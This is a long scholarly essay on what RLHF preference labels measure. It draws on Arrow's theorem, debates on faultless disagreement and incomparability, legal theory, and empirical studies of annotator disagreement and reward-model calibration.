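So far, "rewarding rational choice" has meant inferring a reward from choices that the developer takes to be roughly rational. A developer might instead mean rewarding what people would choose if they knew more and thought harder, or rewarding what is rational for the group as a whole. Both aims are much more ambitious, and a good fit to the labels doesn't show that a reward model has achieved either.

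Philosophers have developed the idea of the better-informed self in ideal-adviser accounts of what is good for a person. Peter Railton's 1986 paper *Moral Realism* gives a well-known example. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, wants milk but doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie, thinking clearly about the real Lonnie's situation, would want him to drink clear fluids. On this account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie whatever he currently wants.

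The idea of an adviser is appealing for preference labels because an adviser would remove plain mistakes. An annotator who was wrong about South Africa's president would change their label once they learned the truth. Developers can partly achieve this by giving annotators more time, reference material and expert help. It is less clear what to do about the labels that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* traces to weak preferences, or to none at all. What these annotators would want after reflection may depend on which considerations they happen to encounter first, in which case the adviser has no definite verdict to give.

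The usual objection is that different people's advisers may still disagree. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. Critics reply that reflection works on the desires a person already has, so people who start with very different desires may not converge. Philosophers also dispute whether complete evidence would leave only one rational view of the facts. Even if it would, two people who agreed on every fact could still care about different things.

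More information wouldn't change which answer the students who asked how to pay for university prefer for themselves. A well-off student who learns everything about grants still can't get one and still finds B too long. The students' advisers might agree that a student who qualifies for a grant should get B and one who doesn't should get A. This is the convergence Smith hopes for, but it doesn't give each answer a single score, because $r(x,y)$ doesn't take the student's income as an input.

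Advisers might agree more often if they were asked which answer the system should give when it doesn't know who is asking. Many of the well-off students might then choose B on reflection, since it is only slightly worse for them and much better for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that the economist Kenneth Arrow similarly distinguished people's tastes in their own consumption from their values about society. Annotation instructions that ask only which answer is "better" leave each annotator to decide whether to pick the answer they prefer for themselves or the one they think the system should give to an unknown user.

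### Can a choice be rational for a group?

Arrow's own question was how to turn the rankings of many people into one ranking for the group. For him, a person's preferences are rational if they can compare any two options and if they are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He asked whether a procedure could produce a group ranking with the same structure while meeting some modest-looking conditions. In their modern form, the requirements are:

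- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person's strict preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

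Arrow proved in 1951 that no procedure meets all of these requirements when there are at least three options and at least two people. Majority voting on pairs fails because it can produce a cycle, as it did with three answers and three equal groups.

A reward model never produces a cycle, because numbers can always be ranked. It must therefore break some other condition, and independence is an obvious candidate. In the following two populations, everyone always picks the answer they prefer, and the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair.

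| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of 50% of annotators | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Ranking of 10% | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| Ranking of 40% | B, C, A | B, A, C |
| Share who prefer A to B | 60% | 60% |
| Best-fitting reward of A minus that of B | −0.28 | 0.34 |

No one's view of A and B differs between the two populations. The only change is that 40% of the annotators have moved C from above A to below it, and this is enough to reverse the order of A and B. (Luce's condition on the odds between two options often goes by the same name. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies that one but, as the table shows, fitting it to pooled choices can violate Arrow's.)

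Few people would dispute the Pareto condition, but a reward model can break it too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a proof by Ge and colleagues (2024) that, when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the standard Bradley-Terry fit can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers. The two answers in the example are almost identical, so the practical loss may be small.

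How much Arrow's theorem matters for RLHF is debatable. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls such results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" and treats them mainly as warnings that no method of aggregation has every desirable property. Arrow considered procedures that combine each person's complete ranking into a single ranking, while a reward model learns from scattered comparisons and the policy can divide its output among several answers. Arrow also excluded information about how strongly people feel, because he thought it made no sense to compare one person's utility with another's. Someone who accepts such comparisons, as in the example of the students, can use that information, and John Harsanyi's theorem gives one argument for adding utilities up.

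In 1954, the economist James Buchanan made a more basic objection. He argued that only individuals have aims, so it makes no sense to call a group rational or irrational unless one imagines it as a being with its own mind. He even saw some merit in majority cycles, because they prevent any majority from imposing its will permanently and today's minority may prevail later.

One reply, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, is that "social preference" is partly a technical term and doesn't presuppose collective desires. Arrow's own reply was that a consistent group ranking keeps the final choice from depending on the path that leads to it. Suppose a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. If the group first votes on A and B and then puts the winner against C, the outcome is C. If it starts with B and C and then puts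 the winner against A, the outcome is A, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

The demand for consistency can be relaxed so that the group's strict preferences have to be transitive but its ties do not. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that the remaining conditions still give some set of people special power. Together they can impose any preference they all share, and each of them can veto the preferences of everyone else.

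Arrow's reply is strong when a group must settle on one option, such as a law or a single policy that answers every student the same way, but Buchanan's objection is stronger when the group doesn't have to. A system advising students about university could ask about their income first and give them different answers. A developer who fits one reward for all of them needs a consistent ranking because the training algorithm works by maximising a number, not because the students share an aim.

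## When two people disagree about the better answer, must one be mistaken?

Two annotators who want different things can each choose well by their own standards. Yet if one thinks answer A is better and the other thinks it isn't, they seem to contradict each other, which usually means one of them is wrong. Philosophers have long argued over whether someone must always be wrong in such cases, mostly using examples about food, art and morals.

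Two annotators, Ana and Ben, might disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better in each of three cases. The first user asks what year the *Titanic* sank, and the answers are 1912 and 1913. The second asks for a joke about a penguin and gets two. The third user's father is dying and doesn't know that the business he founded has just gone bankrupt. She asks whether to tell him, and one answer advises her to while the other advises her not to.

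### The argument that somebody must be wrong

Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He allows that some disputes about taste may involve a mistake. For example, someone who thinks one film star prettier than another may have forgotten what the second one looked like. He asks whether any disagreement can be faultless, and sets out a short argument that none can. Let $p$ be the claim that the first penguin joke is funnier than the second.

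1. Ana believes $p$, and Ben believes not-$p$.
2. It is true that $p$ if and only if $p$.
3. It is a mistake to believe something that is not true.
4. Suppose $p$. Then not-$p$ is not true, so Ben has made a mistake.
5. Suppose not-$p$. Then $p$ is not true, so Ana has made a mistake.
6. Either way, one of them has made a mistake.

The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to jokes, so if it is sound, it applies to every disagreement. It doesn't show who is wrong or whether anyone could find out.

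Realists accept that one side must be mistaken. Nearly everyone is a realist about the *Titanic*, but a realist about humour also thinks that either Ana or Ben is wrong about the joke. Kölbel objects that this view doesn't explain an everyday difference. Two people who disagree about how many others are in a room assume that one of them has miscounted, and they count again, but they don't assume that either is mistaken when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty.

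A milder realism holds that someone can have a false belief without being to blame for it. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends a version in which one party believes something false although both follow the norms for forming beliefs. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, also argues that realism can accommodate the kind of faultless disagreement found in matters of taste, and *Faultless Moral Disagreement* makes a similar case for morals. Kölbel finds it puzzling how either Ana or Ben could end up with a false belief if both understand the question, know everything relevant and reason perfectly.

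The *Titanic* sank in a particular year whatever anyone wrote afterwards, so even a careful reader can get the year wrong by relying on a misprinted encyclopedia. The objection is much stronger for the joke, because it is hard to see what could make one joke funnier than another except the reactions of the people who hear it.

MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, adds that people differ so much about jokes that, if jokes were objectively funny, most people would have to be "humor-blind". Yet hardly anyone is cautious about calling a joke funny, the way colour-blind people are about calling things red. His later work makes the same point about food: people call something tasty if they like its flavour, which would be an obviously unreliable method if tastiness were objective. Davies replies that speakers sometimes depart from this rule, and that objectivism about "not tasty"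 remains possible in those settings. This defence is narrow because it doesn't answer MacFarlane's argument for most everyday talk about food.

### Three ways to reject the argument

Contextualists reject the first premise. On their view, Ana is claiming that the first joke amuses her more, and Ben is claiming that it doesn't amuse him more. Both claims can be true, but then Ana and Ben don't disagree. MacFarlane compares this to one person saying "My name is John" and another saying "My name is not John". Kölbel's objection is about changing one's mind. Suppose someone prefers Matisse to Picasso on Monday and believes that Matisse is the better artist. After looking at more paintings, they decide on Wednesday that this belief was false. They did prefer Matisse on Monday, so the belief can't have been only about their preference.

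Some contextualists answer that people in a conversation share a standard, and that "funny" means funny by that standard. This explains how people in the same conversation can disagree, but not how someone outside it can disagree with them. An adult who overhears ten-year-olds praising a knock-knock joke can think they are wrong without joining in. Annotators usually aren't in a conversation with each other either, since Ana and Ben may label the same case on different days and never hear of each other. A developer can supply the shared standard by asking which joke a ten-year-old would laugh at more. Ana and Ben would then disagree about a fact, and one of them could be wrong.

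Relativists agree that Ana accepts the same claim Ben rejects, but hold that it can be true from one person's perspective and false from another's. Kölbel therefore revises the third premise, defining a mistake as believing something that is not true from one's own perspective. He thinks people learn which subjects allow such differences when they learn the words. A teacher expects a child to agree about the number of chairs in a room, but accepts that the child may find chocolate ice cream delicious even if the teacher doesn't. Believing that a food is delicious goes with wanting to eat it, and people's constitutions differ, so a rule requiring everyone to agree about what is delicious would make little sense.

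MacFarlane shows that two people don't necessarily disagree when one accepts a claim and the other rejects it. If one person accepts at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting and another rejects it at 3 p.m., both may be right, because each was concerned with a different time. Similarly, if Ana judges a joke funny and Ben judges it unfunny, they wouldn't disagree if the accuracy of each judgment depended on the sense of humour of the person who made it. MacFarlane's solution is that both judgments are assessed by the standard of whoever is assessing them. Ana's judgment is accurate and Ben's is not by her sense of humour, and the reverse is true by his. Ana and Ben therefore disagree, because no assessor can count both judgments as accurate.

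This preserves the disagreement but makes "faultless" harder to understand. By Ana's standard, Ben's judgment is inaccurate. On Kölbel's version she can add that Ben has made no mistake, but she has to say this while also saying that the first joke is funnier and that Ben believes otherwise. *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* raises a further problem. Learning that someone disagrees normally gives a person some reason to reconsider, but a faultless disagreement never requires either side to change their mind. MacFarlane suggests that people argue about jokes to change how the other person reacts, since they benefit from sharing a sense of humour and dislike open disagreement.

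Expressivists deny that Ana and Ben are stating facts. In one account Buekens (2009) discusses, "This is tasty!" works like "Yummy!", which expresses a reaction and can't be true or false. A. J. Ayer held a view of this kind and concluded that people cannot really dispute questions of value. Charles Stevenson, another early expressivist, answered that people's attitudes can clash even when their beliefs don't, as when two people want to eat together but at different restaurants. Ana and Ben's attitudes clash if each wants the chatbot to tell their own favourite joke first.

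Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn gave judgments about what is funny a logic, to explain how people can reason about them. Kölbel replies that this brings back the argument that one person must be mistaken. The argument no longer needs the word "true", only the principle that it is a mistake to judge the first joke funnier if it isn't. An expressivist who accepts that principle and ordinary logic must accept that Ana or Ben is mistaken. One who rejects the principle has to explain what it means for them to contradict each other. Stevenson's clash of attitudes seems a better answer, because it describes a real conflict without requiring either person to be at fault.

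### Is the painful truth like the date or the joke?

Part of the disagreement about the dying father may be factual. Ana may assume that he would want to know, while Ben assumes that he is too ill to do anything but worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism, moral objectivists often explain conflicting moral rules this way. People may share a general principle but face different circumstances, or hold different beliefs about them.

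But suppose Ana and Ben agree about everything the father would feel and want, and still disagree about what his daughter should do. The same entry reports several objections to treating this like a disagreement about food. Ralph Wedgwood argues that some moral disagreements involve inexcusable irrationality, at least if people can know the basic moral principles by reflection alone. Annalisa Coliva and Sebastiano Moruzzi argue that relativism can't account for moral progress. If an earlier society's approval of slavery was true by its own standards, it is hard to say later societies corrected an error.

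These objections count against extending relativism to all of morality, but they don't show that the daughter's question has one correct answer. Nearly everyone now thinks one side was badly wrong about slavery. It is much less clear that anyone who would tell the father, or anyone who would keep quiet, has made a comparable mistake. A realist can hold that there is a fact about what she should do and that both annotators are blameless, but would still have to explain what makes one of them wrong.

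### Does the same evidence permit different conclusions?

A related debate concerns rationality rather than truth. It matters to developers who don't think every case has a correct answer but do think that rational annotators should agree. The uniqueness thesis holds that a given body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to a claim, while permissivists hold that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one. *Plausible Permissivism* distinguishes several versions of uniqueness. Attitudinal uniqueness holds that the evidence justifies at most one of belief, disbelief and suspending judgment. Personal uniqueness holds that there is at most one attitude that any person with that evidence may rationally take. Neither version implies that people with different evidence should agree.

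*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* explains that permissivists regard their view as the natural default. Uniqueness is a claim about every case, so a single exception refutes it. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield has suggested belief in God as one possible exception.

Roger White's arguments for uniqueness, published in 2005, are the usual starting point. The blog post *Nothing on my mind* (2019) retells one of them. Suppose somebody wrote an undated letter in either 1431 or 1432, and the evidence permits a historian to believe either. She believes 1432. If she took a pill that made her believe 1431 instead, she would be just as rational, although she had learned nothing new. But taking a pill is an absurd way to date a letter. If weighing the evidence is no better, White argues, it seems arbitrary for her to keep her belief.

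Thomas Kelly, a permissivist, draws on William James's observation that people have two aims in forming beliefs, to gain truths and to avoid errors, and may weigh them differently. Count a true belief as worth 1 and a suspended judgment as worth 0. If a false belief costs 4, believing is worthwhile when its probability $c$ satisfies

$$c - 4(1-c) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c > 0.8$$

If a false belief has a value of −19, the threshold rises to 0.95. When the evidence makes it 90% likely that the year was 1432, a historian with the first set of values believes it and one with the second suspends judgment. Both may be rational. But the difference in values can't make it rational for one historian to believe 1432 and the other 1431, so it supports only a moderate permissivism.

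Schoenfield's reply to White can cover the more extreme case. She argues that people assess evidence by different standards, which may all be rational. Starting probabilities can represent such standards. Suppose one historian initially gives 1432 a probability of 60%, another gives it 20%, and the letter's watermark is twice as likely if the letter dates from 1432 as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the first should now give 1432 a probability of 75% and the second 33%. Neither would think the pill harmless. By her own standards, the first historian would expect it to replace a probably true belief with a probably false one.

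White's side can then ask why she trusts her own standards more than others she admits are equally rational. Much of the debate depends on whether someone who thinks two sets of standards are equally rational must also think them equally reliable. *On “Epistemic Permissiveness”* reconstructs White's arguments in detail and concludes that they fail, but the dispute remains open.

On either side's view, the date of the letter is a matter of fact, not taste. If the first historian dates it to 1432 and the second to 1431, one of them is wrong, even if both are rational. A developer can therefore assume there is one correct answer without assuming that all rational annotators will find it.

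Uniqueness also doesn't carry over directly to preferences. White's pill is troubling because a belief is supposed to match the facts, and the pill would produce a belief regardless of them. Suppose instead that a pill made Ana prefer the second penguin joke. She would laugh at that one, and it isn't obvious that she would have lost anything. Ana and Ben could also agree on every fact about the jokes and still prefer different ones. Uniqueness would require them to agree only if preferring a joke meant believing it was better, and if evidence could settle which joke was better. Realists and their opponents disagree about the second condition.

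### Judges in hard cases

Lawyers have a version of the same dispute. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to a car, but it is less clear whether it applies to a bicycle. H. L. A. Hart thought that every rule in ordinary language has a clear core and an uncertain edge, which he called its open texture. At the edge, he argued, the law doesn't determine the answer, and the judge must make "a fresh choice between open alternatives". The judge should have good reasons for the choice, but another judge could decide differently without getting the law wrong.

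Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases almost always have a right answer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how a judge would look for it. The judge first considers which interpretations fit the existing statutes and earlier decisions well enough, then picks the one that gives the legal system the best moral justification. Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules who could do this perfectly. Real judges often disagree, but Dworkin didn't think this showed that no answer was right, just as a letter can have a correct date even when historians disagree about it.

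He had two main reasons. If judges made new law in hard cases, the losing side would be held to a duty that didn't exist when it acted. And a developed legal system contains so many rules and decisions that two interpretations would very rarely be exactly as good as each other. Hart's defenders can reply that different moral views may rank the surviving interpretations differently. Caputo himself notes that justice and the community's sense of fairness may conflict, and that the judge must then decide between them. He also says it isn't clear that a legal system staffed entirely by Herculeses would reach consistent decisions.

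Caputo compares judges with AI systems. Judges apply earlier decisions to new situations, much as AI systems apply patterns from their training data, and both have to interpret general principles such as fairness. The comparison also fits annotators. An instruction to prefer answers that are honest and kind settles many cases, but it doesn't clearly settle the case of the dying father, where honesty and kindness conflict. On Dworkin's view, Ana or Ben has misunderstood what the instruction requires. On Hart's view, each has made a permissible choice, and a developer who trains on one label and discards the other has in effect made a new rule.

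Hart's account seems a better guide to annotation than Dworkin's. Dworkin's worry about unfairness to the losing side of a lawsuit matters little here, because preference labels don't decide lawsuits. A few pages of instructions also contain far less to interpret than a country's statutes and court decisions, so ties should be much more common than in law.

Judges also publish their reasons, which later judges can use, whereas a label records only a choice. Caputo describes a method that keeps some of the reasons behind a choice. Researchers showed legal experts several possible answers to a question about a mobile game company and asked what would change their preference. One consideration was whether many of the users were children. The researchers then generated new cases that varied these details and asked members of the public to judge them. When Caputo wrote, nobody had used this method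 to train a language model, so its effect on training was unknown.

### When neither answer is better and they are not equal

In his argument about ties, Dworkin assumes that if neither of two options is better, they must be exactly equal. Joseph Raz argued in the 1980s that two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. The usual evidence for incomparability is the small-improvement test.

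Suppose Ana, after careful thought, judges that the advice to tell the father (T) is neither better nor worse than the advice to keep quiet (Q). The developer then shows her T+, which is the same as T but adds a helpful sentence on how to begin the conversation. She agrees that T+ is better than T. If T and Q were exactly equal, any improvement to T should make it better than Q:

$$u(T) = u(Q) \ \text{ and } \ u(T^+) > u(T) \quad\Rightarrow\quad u(T^+) > u(Q)$$

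But Ana may still judge that neither T+ nor Q is better, because one extra sentence does little to settle a conflict between honesty and kindness. If her judgments are right, T and Q were not equal.

Ruth Chang accepts the test but thinks that such options are still comparable. In her best-known example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they aren't equally creative either. Yet Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad painter. Chang considers a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, from the bad one to Michelangelo. She argues that if one painter is comparable with Mozart, a painter who is only slightly better must be too, so Michelangelo is also comparable with Mozart. She calls the relation between them parity, a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal.

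Other philosophers offer more modest explanations. Ana may simply not know which advice is better, in which case she could still be unsure after one piece of advice is slightly improved. Or "better" may be vague, as John Broome argues, so that there is no definite fact about which advice is better. The test shows that Ana doesn't treat the two answers as equal, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

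A form that makes annotators choose does not record whether they found two answers exactly tied, found them incomparable, or did not know which was better. Suppose that people who can't rank T and Q pick each half the time, and do the same with Q and T+, an improved version of T, while 95% pick T+ over T. No set of scores can reproduce these three shares. With equally many labels for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put T+ 0.66 above Q and Q 0.66 above T. The reward model then predicts that 66% of people will choose T+ over Q, when only half do, and that 79% will choose T+ over T, when 95% do. Adding a "no preference" button would still not separate exact ties from incomparability or ignorance. Asking again with one answer improved would help to identify the ties.

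Spizzirri (2026) argues more broadly in *The Specification Trap* that no single utility function can fully represent human values, drawing on Isaiah Berlin's claim that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. He adds that keeping several objectives only postpones the problem, because the system must eventually act, and must then use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or leave the decision to a person. If Berlin is right, the first part of this argument is sound. But Spizzirri is too quick to treat an arbitrary choice as abandoning the attempt to follow human values. Raz holds that a person who picks one of two incomparable options can still act for good reasons. A chatbot could likewise give either piece of advice about the father, or set out both, without implying that the one it gave was better.

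### What a preference label records

On a realist view, a preference label is evidence of a fact. Ana's label for 1912 is useful because she may know when the *Titanic* sank, and it is stronger evidence if she has checked. Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that evidence gives developers a reason to believe something, and they can then use that belief to work out what to do. For factual questions, developers should therefore choose knowledgeable annotators, and agreement between annotators is some sign of reliability.

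A contextualist would treat each label as a report about the person who chose it. Ana's label records that the first joke amuses her more, and Ben's opposite label doesn't count against it. An expressivist would call each label an expression of amusement, like a laugh, but a developer could use it in much the same way as a report. Coyne points out that labels can also be evidence of what a community thinks. The annotators then need to be representative of that community, and low agreement between them isn't a defect. If 60% prefer the first joke, the developer wants to know that percentage, and keeping only the majority label would lose that information.

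MacFarlane's relativism treats a label as part of a dispute. He holds that asserting a claim commits a person to defend it when challenged, and to withdraw it if the defence fails. Anonymous labels fit this account poorly. Ben can't challenge Ana's choice, she can't defend or withdraw it, and neither can influence the other's sense of humour, because their labels are pooled without any exchange between them.

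Labels could also settle a dispute if the annotators had authority to decide it. In what Coyne calls the authority model, their decision gives developers a reason to act even if it isn't evidence that one answer is correct. A single annotator has no such authority, but Coyne suggests that a group might acquire it if it were a random or representative sample of the population and the developers agreed to be bound by its decisions. The 40 or so contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT met neither condition. Many projects better fit a different model, in which annotators extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to consider. A label is then wrong if the developers would have chosen differently, even on a subjective question such as which joke is better.

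The instruction "choose the better answer" can be read in all of these ways. Coyne recommends splitting an annotation task into parts and deciding what each part's labels are for. For the woman's question, a developer could ask palliative-care nurses whether an answer describes her father's condition accurately, and ask a representative group of the public whether a chatbot should advise her to tell him.

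## What lies behind disagreement in preference data?

When two annotators disagree, whether one of them is mistaken depends partly on why they disagree. They may have read the request differently, wanted different things, or barely looked at the answers. Researchers can't learn the reason from most preference datasets, because these contain only one label per comparison.

In *Diverging Preferences*, first released in October 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several annotators labelled each case. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. HelpSteer2's developers had left the cases with high disagreement out of the public version, and Zhang and colleagues put them back.

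A case counted as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the cases in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were divided.

### Ten sources of disagreement

The researchers read 100 cases from each dataset where annotators disagreed and identified ten sources of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new cases from each dataset and agreed with one another moderately well.

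| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Refusing because the system can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
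| | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

A case can have several sources of disagreement, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Length was the most common source. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and received one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Another user's request could reasonably be read in two ways. The user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, and one answer described the server in prose, while the other showed a command prompt as if it were the server.

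Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their examples make this plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the cases. Many pairs of answers differ in length even when annotators agree which is better, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement. The shares are also rough, since even with 100 cases, a share of 38% has a margin of error of almost ten percentage points.

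The "errors" class refers to errors in the answers. An annotator who overlooks an invented fact has made a mistake, but one who notices it and considers it minor may weigh accuracy differently.

### Close calls and expert judges

Because Zhang and colleagues excluded cases in which everyone's preference was slight, their list doesn't cover disagreement between people who find two answers almost equally good. Gooding and Mansoor argue in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that such cases explain much of the disagreement about summaries. In the dataset they used, 22 votes split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a post about planning a road trip. On another pair, where one summary was clearly better, all 22 votes went the same way.

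The researchers who built that dataset also compared summaries. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% after discussing them. If fixed differences in taste had caused most of the disagreement, discussion should have removed much less of it. The researchers may have pointed out errors that others had missed, or settled what a good summary should contain, although some may just have given way. Summaries suit this kind of discussion unusually well, since people can check them against the original text.

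Taking the most common choice of three annotators raised agreement across the whole dataset from 72% to 77%. Gooding and Mansoor then trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate model, but a set with a range of agreement levels produced a more accurate model than the set with the highest agreement. Comparisons that divided annotators were therefore useful in training when combined with clear ones.

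Hiring experts doesn't necessarily produce agreement. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each comparison in MultiPref, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. The expert and crowd labels still produced the same ranking of the six AI models in the dataset, because averages over thousands of comparisons can be stable even when individual labels are not. This is reassuring for ranking AI systems, but less so for training a reward model, which has to learn from the individual cases.

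### How firmly do reward models choose?

If a reward model had learned where people disagree, it would give similar scores to two answers that divide annotators. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B, a small language model, and tried them on 500 new cases from each dataset. The gap between the two answers' scores was about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. For one model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they had strong, opposite preferences, and 0.86 when most called the case a tie.

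Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a small gap between two rewards could identify the strongly divided cases. On their measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The single-score models got between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every label instead of the majority label.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a Bradley-Terry model with enough labels for one pair learns how people split on it. The test cases were new, so the model had to predict disagreement from the text alone. Training on every label made the MultiPref model less certain, even in cases where people agreed. In those cases, the average probability it gave the answer it scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

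Replacing the reward model with a language model as judge didn't solve the problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref cases where annotators disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. When annotators disagreed over whether to comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, separated prompts with one correct answer from prompts with several, and answers that differ in substance from answers that paraphrase each other. They took 25 cases from each of six datasets and asked three annotators to guess how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. They compared the average guess with the predictions of a popular open reward model. The correlation was 0.80 for the 44 prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for the 106 with several. Whether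 the answers were paraphrases made almost no difference to the correlation.

Part of that gap comes from the reward model's training data. Of the 44 prompts with one correct answer, 40 came from datasets it had been trained on, compared with 66 of the 106 others. Within those datasets, the correlation was 0.84 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.69 for the others. The test was also small, and it compared the model with three people's guesses about a hypothetical vote.

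Newer reward models are better at recognising correct answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and keeps the differences among correct answers comparatively small. The leading models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100. But "red" and "green" are equally correct, so the test doesn't measure how a model handles differences in taste.

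Being good at recognising correct answers seems to help reward models little in predicting people's tastes. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), seven reward models scored between 59.0% and 84.1% overall on RewardBench 2, but all scored between 60.0% and 68.7% on subjective everyday questions. Some of these errors are unavoidable if people disagree, but disagreement can't explain all the poor results on subjective tasks. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested preferences between pieces of writing after neutralising objective differences in quality. Ordinary reward models predicted 52.7% of the choices, barely better than chance. Models that reasoned in words before judging predicted 81.8%, so the choices followed patterns that the ordinary models had missed.

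Conflicting labels can also lead a reward model to rely on irrelevant features, such as plain-text formatting. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that this happened in early experiments that mixed opposite preferences, and that stating in advance what each comparison was meant to reward helped to avoid it.

### From one gold label to label variation

Researchers who label text for other purposes have had a similar argument. They used to collect a few labels for each item, settle on one "gold" label and treat the rest as errors. Gooding and Mansoor trace some early doubts about this practice to Cecilia Ovesdotter Alm, who argued in 2011 that subjective tasks neither have nor need a single ground truth. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty called it a myth that every item has one correct label, and argued that disagreement can reveal an ambiguous sentence or a badly defined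 category.

For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski asked people whether one sentence followed from another. People often still disagreed after the researchers collected more judgments and varied how much context they showed, so the disagreements couldn't be dismissed as noise. In 2022 Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation", which doesn't imply that anyone has made an error. Much research on preference data now starts from the view that disagreement isn't necessarily error, although it is easy to apply this view too quickly. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) argues that majority labels hide value judgments about offensive posts, but acknowledges that with three labels per post, a 2–1 split could also mean that one annotator misread the post.

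### Labels without a settled preference

Treating variation as information assumes that each label expresses its annotator's view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that many labels don't. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave almost unrelated answers, as though they had no opinion. Later experiments showed that people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

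Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of label:

- A non-attitude comes from an annotator who has no preference and answers because the task requires it. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- A constructed preference is a judgment someone forms on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. An annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
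- A measurement artefact results from a fault in the task or from inattention. One annotator gave an answer that merely repeated the prompt 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.
- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, though these may not be fully settled.

One proposal for checking whether annotators have stable preferences is to ask them the same question twice, reword it, reverse the order of the answers, and compare their judgments on different questions about the same value. If an annotator's labels don't match, the annotator may not have a stable preference. But these tests would miss cases where annotators interpret the instructions differently from one another, as long as each is consistent. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test even though they are judging different things.

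### How inconsistent are annotators?

PRISM contains some accidental repeats, in which the same person scored an answer to the same prompt more than once. Out of 683 candidate pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 in which the same annotator had scored answers to very similar prompts at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The answers were identical in only 65 of the 136, so some of the other score differences may have been justified. In 44 pairs, the prompt, answer and AI model were all the same. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

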